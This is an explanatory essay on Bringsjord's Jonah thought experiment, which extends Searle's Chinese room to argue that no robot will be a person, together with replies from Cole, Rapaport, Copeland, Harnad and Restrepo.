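# Bringsjord's Jonah argument and related Chinese room arguments against robot persons

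## What did Bringsjord want to prove, and what did he take from Searle?

The Jonah argument is a thought experiment about a man who runs a whole computer program in his head. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, published it in 1992 as part of a longer argument that no robot will ever be a person. He developed it from the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 and that philosophers still debate. Both concern whether running the right program is enough to give something a mind.

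In *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be*, Bringsjord (1994) reduced the case he had made in *What Robots Can and Can't Be* (Bringsjord, 1992) to two theses. First, he predicts that AI will keep producing machines that can pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing test. Second, he predicts that the Person Building Project, his name for the effort by AI researchers and cognitive scientists to build a machine that is itself a person, "will inevitably fail". He supports the second thesis mainly by attempting to refute the proposition that persons are automata.

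### The Turing test prediction

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A computer passes if it can hold a typed conversation well enough for a judge to take it for a human, and Turing thought we should count such a computer as intelligent. Anyone who agrees with him will find Bringsjord's two theses hard to reconcile, since a machine that passes ever harder tests ought to be getting closer to having a mind. Bringsjord thinks a machine's behaviour can improve indefinitely without the machine getting any closer to being a person.

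He expected the improvement to go very far. In an excerpt that the bookseller Ex Libris gives for *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, he writes that the world is heading towards *Blade Runner*, the film in which only a scanner trained on the pupils can tell androids from humans. The classroom puzzle of how you know that the person next to you has a mind would then become a serious practical matter. Bishop (2023), in *Review of "Not Quite Like Us?"*, quotes the book's fourth page, where Bringsjord accepts that the boundary between persons and robots will blur but holds that significant differences will persist. Bringsjord also tries to advance the progress he predicts. In one chapter, he works through the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze" and sketches an algorithm for solving murder mysteries.

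Much of this prediction has since come true, as language models now hold fluent conversations. But the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that there is no single Turing test. The models pass in friendly conversation with ordinary users, but an expert who probes them aggressively can still tell them from a human. Rapaport also argues that passing a Turing test does not settle whether they are intelligent, so their success does not by itself count against Bringsjord's other thesis.

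### Persons, automata and the form of the argument

An automaton here is a machine whose behaviour a program fully describes. The standard example is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape according to a finite table of rules. It can carry out any procedure that a digital computer can. A Turing machine is a mathematical object and has no hardware. A robot physically realizes an automaton when the robot's states and changes carry out the program's steps. *How minds can be computational systems* (Rapaport, 1998) quotes a passage from the book in which Bringsjord says that the robots in question will be "physical instantiations of automata", built from something like present-day silicon or perhaps from something as extravagant as optical hardware.

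"Person" is harder to pin down. Rapaport complains that Bringsjord, in a 1998 paper defending the same conclusion, offers no definition of the word. What Bringsjord does offer elsewhere is a list. In a later article on computer games, Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, names five properties that distinguish persons, drawn from an account he published in 1997:

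- the ability to communicate in a language
- autonomy, or free will
- creativity
- phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt side of experience
- robust abstract reasoning, such as inventing a conceptual scheme and switching from one scheme to another

The list fits the book's two theses well, but it came later, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the book's own definition. In the book, Bringsjord grants for the sake of argument that AI will reach the linguistic powers of a human person, although he thought the machines of the day could not match a toddler. He bases his case on the other four properties.

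He can manage without a definition because his arguments share a form that needs only one well-chosen property, call it G:

1. Persons have G.
2. No automaton can have G.
3. Therefore persons are not automata.

The argument's form is valid, because a person who was an automaton would both have G and be unable to have it. The failure of the Person Building Project follows only if its robots have to be automata and need G to count as persons. Otherwise a critic could agree that human beings have G and robots lack it, but say that robots will be persons of another kind. Bringsjord rules out this reply, at least for the branch of AI that builds minds out of formal logic, by holding that the project succeeds only if its robots have every significant mental property that persons have. How reasonable this condition is depends on the property. Few people would refuse to call something a person because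 it lacked a minor quirk of human psychology, but a thing that understood nothing would be a poor candidate.

Besides the arguments that start from Searle and from functionalism, Bringsjord argues for the same conclusion from Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof, from free will, and from introspection.

The introspection argument, as Rapaport reconstructs it, has this form. Here G is a modest kind of infallibility: necessarily, if you believe that you seem to be in pain, then you do seem to be in pain. If a robot's beliefs are formulas stored in a knowledge base, a hardware fault could add the formula for "I seem to be in pain" while the robot seems to itself to be in no pain. The robot would then be wrong about something on which, according to Bringsjord, persons cannot be wrong. Rapaport answers that a better-designed robot need not equate believing something with having a formula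 in a store. He adds that a fault in a human brain might cause the same error, in which case persons do not have G either. A critic can respond to any argument of this form in the same two ways, by saying that some automaton could have the property or that persons do not really have it.

### Functionalism and the Chinese room

Functionalism is the view that most directly conflicts with Bringsjord's. It holds that a state is a pain, a belief or a wish because of the causal role it plays in a system, regardless of the material that plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares this to being a doorstop, because anything that holds the door is one, whatever it is made of. Part of functionalism's appeal is that it allows creatures with a quite different physiology to feel pain. On this view, an alien with no neurons could be in pain if something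 inside it did what the relevant neurons do in us.

The computational version of functionalism adds that these roles are roles in processing information. Whatever runs the right program then has the mind that goes with it, so building a person requires only finding the program and running it on any hardware that can run it. Bringsjord has to block this conclusion. In his sixth chapter, he does so by appealing to the absurd materials on which a program could in principle run. In his fifth, titled "Searle", he returns to the Chinese room.

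Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, begins by separating two views of AI. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and he does not object to it. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. His example is the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer "no", although this isn't stated in the story. Programs like Schank's gave the same answer by drawing on stored information about what happens in restaurants.

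To test the claim that such a program understands the story, Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another purely by their shapes, and to work out which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script (background information), the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program, but he doesn't know any of these labels. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that no one outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

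Searle also has the people outside send in stories and questions in English, a detail that short retellings tend to omit. The man answers these because he knows what the words mean, but he answers the Chinese ones by manipulating symbols according to their shapes. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, so their quality does not show that he understands only the English.

Searle, in the room, has the inputs, the outputs and any program you like, yet he understands nothing of the Chinese stories. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand them either, at least not because of the program. He concludes more generally that running a program is never by itself enough for intentionality, the feature of mental states by which they are about something.

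Searle's argument establishes less than Bringsjord needs. Searle holds that brains are machines that think, and he allows that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain might think too. He calls the idea that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation "incredible", but says he has not shown it to be false. The Chinese room argument therefore leaves open the possibility that a person is an automaton whose biology supplies whatever the program leaves out. Bringsjord's thesis that persons are not automata excludes that possibility, so he has to find the extra premises elsewhere.

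### The systems reply and the memorized program

Before Searle published the example, he tried it on several people working in AI, and he lists their answers by place of origin. The one from Berkeley is the systems reply. Its defenders concede that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but say this doesn't matter because he is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper, the pencils and the stores of Chinese symbols. They hold that the whole system understands the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a counter-example by the philosopher David Cole that gives the reply some support. In it, each of a man's neurons is itself conscious. None of the neurons understands English, and they would find it implausible that their joint activity could produce such an understanding, yet the man does understand English.

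Searle answers by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and the stores of symbols and does all the calculations in his head. He can even work outdoors. He now contains the entire system, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because everything in the system is in him.

This answer works well against the reply as the Berkeley group put it. The group had attributed the understanding to a whole of which the man was only a part, and there is no longer a larger whole that includes him. But the answer relies on the inference that if the man does not understand something, nothing inside him understands it either, and a defender of strong AI can reject that inference.

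It also matters that the ability in question is understanding. In 1948 Turing described what he called a paper machine for chess, a set of written instructions that let a person produce chess moves without knowing the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether someone who memorized the instructions and worked through them in his head would then know how to play chess. Saying yes is not so strange, since making good moves is a good part of playing chess. It is much stranger to say that a man understands a story when he has no idea it is about a restaurant.

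Searle treats the memorized program as a quick rejoinder, and says he feels somewhat embarrassed to give even this answer. He does not describe what sort of man could memorize such a program, or what running it would be like for him. Bringsjord makes the rejoinder the centre of his own argument. Jonah never has a ledger or scratch paper, so defenders of the original systems reply cannot point to anything beyond him. The case also tests functionalism more directly, because the individual who runs the program is the one whose understanding is in question. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, Jonah would understand it.

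## How does the Jonah argument work?

Bringsjord (1993), in *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems*, calls Jonah "a mono savant" with a talent for "flawlessly visualizing every aspect of Turing machine computation". A savant has an isolated ability far beyond the ordinary, such as naming the weekday of any date in history. Jonah can picture a machine at work without ever losing track of it.

Suppose Jonah receives a program that can hold a written conversation in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. To run it, he pictures a machine with a tape divided into squares, a head resting on one square, and a table of rules that determines what the machine does next. A Chinese message enters as a string of marks on the tape. Jonah notes the mark under the head, finds the rule that applies, pictures the head changing the mark and moving one square, and repeats these steps until the machine halts. The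 marks that remain are the reply, which he passes on without knowing what the conversation was about.

Programmers do not write programs as Turing machine tables, so someone would first have to translate the program into one. A suitable table always exists. Jonah or someone else could do this without affecting the argument, as long as the original program contains no English notes from which Jonah could learn what the symbols mean.

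The tiny steps make it harder to suppose that Jonah would pick up some Chinese along the way than that Searle's man would. Searle's man compares whole Chinese characters, and after some years he might notice that certain characters keep appearing together. Jonah sees only a mark change on a square, then another mark on another square.

### Following a machine without knowing what it does

A register machine shows the same thing on a smaller scale. It is another idealized computer, and it can compute whatever a Turing machine can. It has a fixed number of registers, each of which holds a whole number, and its instructions do little more than add one to a register, take one away, or check whether a register is empty. The following example is not Bringsjord's. Jar A holds 2 beads, jar B holds 3, and there are two instructions:

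1. If A is empty, stop.
2. Otherwise take one bead from A, add one to B, and go back to the first instruction.

After one pass A holds 1 bead and B holds 4. After two passes A holds 0 and B holds 5, and the machine stops, having added 2 and 3. A small child could picture every step and get the final state right without knowing that this was addition, or even that addition exists.

The jars show that someone can run a program perfectly without knowing what it does. They do not show that understanding is absent everywhere, because adding beads never required any. Rapaport, who believes that cognition is computable, describes a richer case. His program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but it also has stored information about arithmetic and can converse in ordinary language. If you ask what it is doing, it explains what a greatest common divisor is and how it computes one, much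 like a student who has just learned the method. Rapaport thinks we can say that such a program understands what it is doing.

Jonah could picture that program too, but he would learn nothing about divisors, because he would see the explanations only as marks on squares. If Rapaport is right about the program, then either Jonah understands the explanations without noticing, or something other than Jonah understands them.

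### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out as follows. The words in quotation marks are Bringsjord's, and the rest is a reconstruction.

1. Suppose that some program, P, is enough for understanding Chinese, so that whatever runs P understands Chinese because it runs P.
2. Jonah could run P, by "flawlessly visualizing every aspect" of a Turing machine that carries it out.
3. While running P, Jonah would understand no Chinese.
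4. So P is not enough for understanding Chinese. Nor is any other program, because Jonah could run that one too.
5. Understanding language is a significant mental property of persons, and a robot must have it to be a person.
6. The robots of the Person Building Project could get this understanding only from their programs.
7. So no robot that the Project builds will be a person.

The Jonah argument's opening supposition is about programs, not behaviour. Bringsjord has a separate, much shorter argument against judging by behaviour, which he calls the argument from serendipity. A program that strings sentences together by a crude method has some tiny chance of fooling even a very clever judge, and if it did, it would have passed the Turing test without being conscious. In a response printed with Bringsjord's paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected that chimpanzees might type out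 Shakespeare by chance, and this would tell us nothing about how Shakespeare did it. A defender of strong AI can also reply that the lucky program was the wrong program, but this reply fails against the Jonah argument because Jonah will run whichever program the defender picks.

Jonah does not have to exist for the argument to work, because a single possible exception refutes the claim that running P always brings understanding. No human brain could hold a machine of the size required, and a person working through it step by step would take absurdly long to answer a greeting. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, says this is no problem in principle for Searle's version. He also dismisses as ad hoc speculation the suggestion that computation turns into thought once it runs fast enough. Anyone who makes that suggestion has given up the original claim, since they now require a certain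 speed as well as the right program.

The size of the task does weaken the argument in another way. We are confident that Jonah understands nothing because we imagine ourselves doing what he does, but we only manage to imagine something like the jars. A mind that keeps track of billions of steps without an error would be very unlike ours, so we can reasonably doubt our sense of what Jonah would understand. Still, the critic needs more than this doubt, because nobody has explained how picturing more marks on more squares would teach Jonah what any of them mean.

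Another objection is that Jonah does not run the program but merely imagines a machine that does. Bringsjord connects this objection with a published 1992 discussion among Patrick Hayes, Harnad and others, and he says that his proof disarms it. Most of us can imagine a car engine running without picturing what each piston does, and nobody would say that an engine is running in our heads. Jonah, by contrast, pictures every step. Each state he pictures leads to the next as the table requires, and if one mark on the tape had been different, he would have pictured a different step. We ordinarily require this of a physical thing before we say that it runs a program.

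Jonah does follow the rules on purpose and could stop whenever he liked. But Harnad calls it "special pleading" to say that a computer is the right kind of implementation and a human being the wrong kind, because strong AI began by saying that the kind of implementation doesn't matter. His reply works against critics who grant that Jonah runs the program. Critics who deny that he runs it can still hold that the material doesn't matter, but they need to explain what running a program is in a way that includes a laptop and excludes Jonah.

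### From Jonah to everything that runs the program

So far the argument concerns only Jonah. To conclude that nothing understands Chinese merely by running P, Bringsjord needs a reason to think that everything else that runs P also lacks what Jonah lacks. Harnad supplies one, although he was writing about Searle's man, not Jonah. Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's paper. He had set out to refute Searle's argument but ended up defending it because he found most of the popular objections so poor.

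Bringsjord starts from a view his opponents accept, the computational version of functionalism, which he calls computationalism. If the right program, P, is enough for a mind on any hardware, then everything that runs P has the same mental states, at least those that P is supposed to produce. So if one thing that runs P lacks understanding, they all do.

Normally a person cannot find out directly whether another creature has mental states, because that would require becoming the creature. But if a mental state is nothing more than a computational state, a person can enter the same computational state and see whether the mental state comes with it. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". A computationalist can avoid this test by saying that the material matters or that the states are not mental, but either answer abandons computationalism.

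The periscope works only if Jonah would notice that he understood. Harnad acknowledges that the whole argument depends on understanding being a conscious state. Someone might therefore reply that Jonah understands Chinese unconsciously. Harnad answers that unconscious mental states make sense, if at all, only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and that they should be brief. We are willing to say that we knew a phone number if our fingers can dial it when we cannot recall it, but that is different from exchanging letters for a lifetime without understanding a word of them.

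Jonah *is* otherwise conscious, so only the second half of Harnad's answer counts against unconscious understanding in him. A simpler reason to doubt that he unconsciously understands Chinese is that what we know without being aware of it usually affects what we do, and the meaning of the Chinese doesn't affect anything Jonah does for himself. If someone tells him in Chinese that the building is on fire, he will picture the machine producing a suitably alarmed reply, but he won't try to leave.

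The example also shows the weak point of the periscope. Jonah had a mind before he received the program and keeps it while he runs it, and his report that he understands nothing comes from that mind. If computationalism is true, he may be running two programs at once, his own and P, and the first may have no access to what the second produces. Bringsjord knew of this objection, which he calls "the multiple person rebuttal" and associates with the philosopher David Cole and the computer scientist Michael Dyer.

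Harnad compares such proposals to the speculations people could use to save creationism. But he accepts that they keep the Chinese room argument from being a proof, and calls its conclusion "the only plausible prediction based on what we know". Bringsjord makes the stronger claim that he *proves* computationalism false with Jonah's help. Harnad's estimate is safer, because the inference from Jonah to everything in Jonah is plausible, but the periscope relies on it without establishing it.

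Most of Searle's opponents reject the inference. In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1*, Restrepo (2012) says they almost all agree that the mental properties of the man in the room are irrelevant to whether computational cognitive science is true. Restrepo disagrees and argues that these properties are exactly what matters. If he is right, Bringsjord is at least right to look for understanding in the person who carries out the program.

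### From no understanding to no person

Even if the first half of the argument succeeds and no program is enough for understanding, it might still be possible to build a machine that understands. A robot is also a physical object, and its physical properties might contribute what the program cannot. Bringsjord describes the Project's robots as physical instantiations of automata, which allows for this possibility. He therefore needs the further premise that their hardware adds nothing to their understanding.

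Functionalists have to grant him that premise, because they hold that the material is irrelevant. Someone who wants to build a person but is not a functionalist can reject it, as can Searle, who allows that an artefact with a brain's causal powers might think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's original case rests on two claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax (the manipulation of symbols by their shape) doesn't suffice for semantics (their meaning). The Jonah argument supports only the second claim.

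Harnad draws the limit in much the same place. He thinks the Chinese room shows that cognition cannot be *all* computation, and that Searle went too far in concluding that it is not computation at all. The periscope works only on a system that is supposed to have a mind solely because of its program. If part of what a machine does is not computation, a man who runs its program is not doing everything the machine does, so his failure to understand is not evidence about whether the machine understands. Such a machine would not support computationalism, as Harnad points out, but that would matter little to a company that had built one.

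Bringsjord's own opinion goes well beyond what the Jonah argument can support. In 1993 he was inclined to believe that no candidate AI, and perhaps nothing physical, would ever have genuine beliefs about the world outside it. Since people do have such beliefs, this left him at least agnostic about substance dualism, the doctrine that human agents are incorporeal. He also held that people are symbol systems, but of an "infinitary" kind that no Turing machine can match. That view fits poorly with the thought experiment, because it is hard to see why Jonah would start to understand Chinese if he could also visualize infinitary processes. Bringsjord can reply that something other than the processing makes people understand, but defenders of robot persons can say the same about robots.

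The meaning of "person" is also in question. Rapaport expects that we will come to treat machines that pass the Turing test as persons, with moral and perhaps legal standing, and he notes that corporations already count as persons in law. He thinks it would be wrong to harm such a machine even if Bringsjord is right that it is not a person. But how we ought to treat the machine does not settle Bringsjord's question, which is whether it has the mental life of a person.

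### The dispute over the logic of the book's case

Bringsjord and the philosopher Larry Hauser debated the logic of Bringsjord's case in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Hauser reviewed Bringsjord's book there in 1997. Bringsjord (2000) replied in the three-page *Clarifying the Logic of Anti-Computationalism*, and Hauser (2000) answered in the same issue with *Ordinary Devices*, also three pages long.

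Rapaport quotes two propositions from Bringsjord's 1998 paper that show one difficulty with that logic. The first is that persons are Turing machines, and the second is that computationalists will succeed in building persons. Bringsjord rejects both, and he tries to infer the falsity of the second from the falsity of the first. Facts about human beings alone cannot support that inference, because some Turing machine might still be a nonhuman person.

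The reverse inference isn't strictly valid either. Rapaport says that Bringsjord must deny that persons are Turing machines, because Bringsjord expects AI to build machines that pass the Turing test but not to build persons. But persons might be Turing machines whose program nobody ever finds, even if engineers build convincing imitations.

Rapaport distinguishes between saying that cognition is computable and saying that it is computation. We can compute the planets' positions from Kepler's laws, but the planets do not move by computing them. Human thought might likewise be computable without being computation. Bringsjord would then be right that people do not think by running a program, but according to Rapaport, a device that did carry out the computations describing human thought would still think.

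An argument that starts from a special human power does not count against this position unless it also shows that a machine needs the same power. The Jonah argument starts from the program instead. If it works, it shows that carrying out the computations would not make Rapaport's device understand anything, whatever is true of human brains. It therefore gives more direct support to the prediction that the Person Building Project will fail than to the thesis that persons are not automata, from which Bringsjord hoped to derive that prediction.

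## Could something in Jonah understand Chinese even if he does not?

Restrepo points out that nearly everyone who writes about the Chinese room accepts that the man in it understands no Chinese. They disagree about what follows. Bringsjord takes Jonah's failure to understand as proof that running the program is not enough for understanding. Many critics answer that running it may well produce understanding, but not in Jonah himself.

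Critics can't use the original systems reply here, because Jonah is not part of any larger system. If something other than Jonah understands Chinese, it must be either a part of him or something new that comes into being while he runs the program. A few critics instead say that Jonah himself understands Chinese, regardless of what he tells us.

### A part of Jonah

In a 2002 paper, *The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View*, the philosopher Jack Copeland attacked Searle's inference that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. By the same reasoning, "Jonah does not understand Chinese" does not entail "no part of Jonah understands Chinese". Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is catching a cricket ball. Modules in a fielder's brain solve tensor equations to make the catch possible, though the fielder may never have heard of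 a tensor.

Copeland makes a similar complaint about the original room. There the faulty inference was that the whole room does not understand Chinese because one part of it, the man, does not. By having the man memorize the program, Searle made him the whole, and so replaced that inference with another doubtful one, from what the whole lacks to what a part of it lacks.

Copeland argues only that the man's failure to understand Chinese does not entail that no part of him understands it. He does not claim that any part does. His point has little force unless a part can understand something that the whole does not, and some properties cannot belong to a part without belonging to the whole. For example, if Jonah has never been to Beijing, no part of him has. The cricket example supports Copeland about calculation, since something in the fielder works out an answer that the fielder could not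 work out himself, but few people would say that the module understands tensors. Bringsjord could therefore accept Copeland's logic and add the premise that only a whole person can understand a language.

The philosopher Margaret Boden holds something very like that premise, and she uses it against Searle. She writes that intentional states such as understanding English are "properties of people, not of brains". The man who runs the program does the work of a brain, so on her view Searle was wrong to look for the understanding in him. It would be just as wrong to look for it in some part of Jonah, so we would have to look for another person.

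Whether this affects the Jonah argument depends on how we word its opening supposition. Suppose that whatever runs P understands Chinese. Jonah runs P, so he should understand Chinese. He doesn't, so the supposition is false, and we need no inference about his parts to show it. Restrepo's version of the Chinese room argument takes this form and is valid. Copeland's objection applies to a weaker supposition, that when P runs, *something* comes to understand Chinese.

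The claim under dispute was never fixed, though a defender of Bringsjord may complain that this changes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schank, whose story-reading programs Searle took as his example, published a 1978 paper that attributes understanding to the computer in its title and to the program in its text. The weaker supposition also matters, because if running a program always brought an understanding mind into existence somewhere, engineers could make minds by programming.

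### A second person

David Cole's *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, presented in 1990 and published in 1991, considers whether another person could be the one who understands Chinese. Rapaport (1990), in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, his comments on the talk, quotes a surprising concession from it. Cole grants that Searle has proved that no computer will ever understand a natural language, but he limits this to the computer itself. He thinks a running program might create a new entity that is distinct from the computer, exists only because of what the computer is doing, and does understand Chinese.

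Cole calls this entity a virtual person, by analogy with a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only through a program running on another computer, as when emulation software makes one kind of chip behave like another. Marvin Minsky, and Aaron Sloman with Monica Croucher, had already suggested a similar idea when Searle's paper first appeared.

Part of Cole's case rests on what the conversation would be about. Schank's programs answered questions about a customer in a restaurant, so it hardly mattered whose answers they were. A program that can pass an unrestricted Turing test must also answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?". If someone asks Jonah these questions in Chinese, the replies will not be about his own height or breakfast. His memories and opinions have no influence on the replies, and he contributes only the work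 of running the program.

Cole's other argument is more formal. In what he calls the Kornese room, one large program can converse in both Chinese and Korean, but no information passes between its two halves. The Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker seem to have different memories and personalities, and each denies knowing the other's language. Call them C and K, and let Jonah run the program. With Jonah in place of Searle, the argument that Rapaport sets out goes as follows:

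1. C and K are different individuals.
2. C is Jonah if and only if K is Jonah, since he runs both halves in the same way.
3. So Jonah is either both of them or neither.
4. He cannot be both, or C and K would be the same individual.
5. So he is neither, and C is someone other than Jonah.

Cole adds that someone else could replace the man halfway through while the same Chinese speaker carried on talking.

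Both arguments depend on the assumption that the Chinese speaker exists. Novelists write dialogue for characters whose memories and opinions differ from their own, and nobody concludes that the characters have minds. Nor does anyone conclude this about video game characters, which defenders of virtual minds often use as a model. Cole supports only the conditional claim that if running the program creates understanding, the understanding belongs to someone other than Jonah.

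That is still enough to keep Bringsjord's argument from being a proof. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", and Jonah's failure to find a second mind in himself doesn't rule them out either. As the philosopher John Haugeland explains, Searle asks what it would be like to implement another mind, but the implementer's experience doesn't show what the other mind understands.

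It is less clear whether the critics can go further and show that a second mind is possible. The philosopher Michael Shaffer argued in 2009 that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question. He argued that a version about possibility succeeds, because in some possible worlds understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. Bringsjord would deny that such worlds exist. He could add that if understanding emerged in a world only because its laws of nature were different, the program would not be enough by itself to produce understanding.

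### Is a second person absurd?

Cole and the philosopher Ned Block compare the case to multiple personality, which makes it sound less absurd to say that two people share Jonah's head. One would be Jonah, who knows no Chinese, and the other would know only Chinese. David Chalmers similarly describes the Chinese room as two mental systems in one physical space, and calls the operator a "demon" whose experiences are irrelevant. The comparison with multiple personality is limited, because neither personality in such a patient exists as a result of the other deliberately working through a table of rules. The second person in Jonah's head would depend on pictures that Jonah forms on purpose, and would vanish if he stopped forming them.

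The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds the second mind hard to believe for another reason. He imagines a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He then says it is very implausible that a person could carry out an algorithm and so give rise to an understanding that does not "impinge in any way upon his own consciousness". Jonah's case seems to make this even harder to believe, because he is aware of every step that is supposed to produce the second mind.

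But Jonah is aware of the steps one at a time. If a thought in Chinese is a pattern spread over billions of steps, he can picture every step and still miss the pattern, just as the child with the two jars can follow every bead without noticing the addition. Penrose's claim that the first mind would notice the second is an intuition, and he needs a reason for it.

It is harder to say what the second person *is*. Olson (2019) points out in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* that if programming a computer produces thought, some being must do the thinking, and that philosophers have hardly discussed which one. His candidates include the computer, a part of it, and the program. In our case, Cole has already ruled out Jonah himself. The program existed before Jonah learned it and stays the same while he runs it, so it is hard to see how it could come to understand anything. Anyone who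 says the thinker is a part of Jonah has to say which part.

Olson thinks a satisfying account of what a virtual mind would be is hard to find. Defenders of virtual minds should provide one, but failing to do so doesn't refute them, because philosophers also disagree about whether the thinker in an ordinary human being is an animal, a brain or something else.

If Cole is right, no machine will ever be a person, and the Person Building Project will fail, as Bringsjord predicts. But its engineers may still create persons by running programs on machines that are not themselves persons.

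### Understanding without knowing it

Rapaport is sympathetic to Cole but thinks that the man understands Chinese too. He accepts that the Kornese argument is valid but objects that identity is the wrong relation to ask about. Jonah *implements* C rather than being identical to it, and one thing can implement both C and K without making them the same. So Jonah may still understand what C understands, even if he is not C. Rapaport therefore directly denies the premise that Jonah would understand no Chinese while running P.

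On this view, a process, meaning a program in execution, understands Chinese. The program is passive, like the text of a play, and the process is more like an actor performing it. A process consists of the program and a changing record of the next instruction and the variables' values. In Jonah's case, the program is the table of rules, and the record is the tape as he currently pictures it, the machine's state, and the position of its head.

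Rapaport then argues that if something understands at the top level of a computer system, so does everything beneath it. His example is CASSIE, a language-using program that his research group at Buffalo built. The group wrote CASSIE in a system for representing knowledge, and wrote that system in the programming language Lisp. On one of their computers, software translated the Lisp into another language, C, and the C into machine code. Rapaport says that if CASSIE understands English, so does the computer at the bottom, because understanding English is what the computer is doing at that moment. He argues that we can't stop at the last virtual machine and exclude the physical one, since engineers could in principle build any virtual machine as hardware. He concludes that Jonah understands Chinese, because Jonah is the physical machine at the bottom of his own system.

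A universal Turing machine, which can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes if given a description of that machine, makes the argument more exact. Let T be a machine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so that T(a, b) = g, and let D be a description of T. Then for the universal machine U, U(D, a, b) = g. According to Rapaport, U computes greatest common divisors whether it steps through T's rules or identifies the function T computes and uses a different method. Jonah, like U in the first case, steps through the rules of a machine that converses in Chinese.

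This reasoning works for divisors because anything that reliably gets the right number by following a procedure has computed it. If understanding worked the same way, anything that reliably produced the right replies by following a procedure would understand them. But Searle and Bringsjord deny this, so the comparison can't prove it to them.

Rapaport still has to explain how Jonah could understand Chinese and sincerely deny it, and he offers several comparisons:

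- A student works through a Turing machine's rules without knowing that they find greatest common divisors, or even what a greatest common divisor is.
- A Korean scholar speaks eloquently about some plays without knowing that they are translations of Shakespeare, so he understands Shakespeare but doesn't know that he does.
- Someone who presses the keys of a calculator as instructed is adding, although he may deny it.

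He develops the last of these furthest. He can add two numbers in his head while also adding them on a calculator, and the two methods need not be connected. Similarly, he thinks the man in the room has two unconnected ways of understanding a language, one for English and one for Chinese.

Only the scholar in these examples understands a text. He knows what happens in the plays but not who wrote them, whereas Jonah doesn't know what a single sentence is about. The student and the calculator user are more like Jonah, but they unknowingly compute rather than understand, and nobody disputes that Jonah computes. Rapaport sees a further difficulty with the calculator example, since the calculator may do the adding while the person only presses the keys.

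He ends the paper unsure whether to say that he is adding or only that adding is going on. He is firmer in the letter he sent to Cole with his draft, where he says that the machine understands, whether it is virtual or physical, and that the man understands Chinese while he executes the program but not when he stops. That would be a strange sort of knowledge, since ordinary speakers of Chinese still know the language when they are asleep.

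### Can symbol manipulation be enough?

These comparisons are meant to explain how Jonah could understand Chinese without noticing it, but they don't show that he understands it. To argue that Jonah does, Rapaport relies on two claims he had defended in earlier papers, including *Syntactic Semantics* (1988).

One argument is that understanding a language is what programmers call an abstract data type, a structure defined by its operations, regardless of how it is built. For example, anything that lets you put an item on top and take the top item off is a stack, whether the items are plates or numbers. If understanding Chinese is like this, a program that implements the structure really understands Chinese and does not merely simulate someone who does.

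The other claim is that understanding can be purely syntactic. On Rapaport's account, a speaker connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers through an inner representation of hamburgers. The word and the representation are both inside the same system, so a program that only handles symbols can work with the relation between them. On the usual view, meaning relates a word to something in the world, which such a program cannot reach.

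Rapaport's objection goes further than the ones about parts and second persons because it tries to explain where the understanding would come from. But Jonah is an awkward case for it, because he pictures the marks for the word, the marks that represent the hamburger and every link between them, yet has no idea that anyone is talking about food. Rapaport can answer that the links produce understanding in the process, whether or not they produce it in Jonah. But that would be something like Cole's second person, and Rapaport would no longer have a reason to say that Jonah himself understands.

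### Restrepo's man who understands

Restrepo also thinks that the man understands, but his first argument, which Bringsjord would welcome, is against the systems reply. Before electronic computers, a computer was a person who calculated by rote for a business or a government office, and Turing modelled his machines on such people. Restrepo thinks the systems reply is no better than a manager refusing to pay them because the real calculating was done by a system made up of the clerk, the office, the papers and the pencils. He also compares it to a lawyer telling the jury that his client is innocent because the killer was the system composed of the client and his gun.

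On this view the man *is* the computer, and whether he understands confirms or refutes computationalism. Restrepo adds that his case applies more easily when the man has memorized the program. Jonah has no external aid, not even a pencil, that could be credited with part of any understanding.

The clerk and the gunman are good examples against the view that a man and his pencil together have a mind. They don't help much against Cole, who agrees that Jonah does the calculating but asks whether the calculating creates someone else. The gunman is a poor comparison here because nobody thinks that firing a gun creates another person.

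After treating the man's own mind as decisive, Restrepo (2012) turns against Searle in a second paper and disputes that the man "undoubtedly" understands no Chinese. He thinks the evidence, on balance, suggests that the man does understand it, and he wants to treat the question scientifically. He is right that Jonah's own report doesn't settle the matter. People know many things they cannot report, such as the rule that makes "big red bus" sound better to an English speaker than "red big bus".

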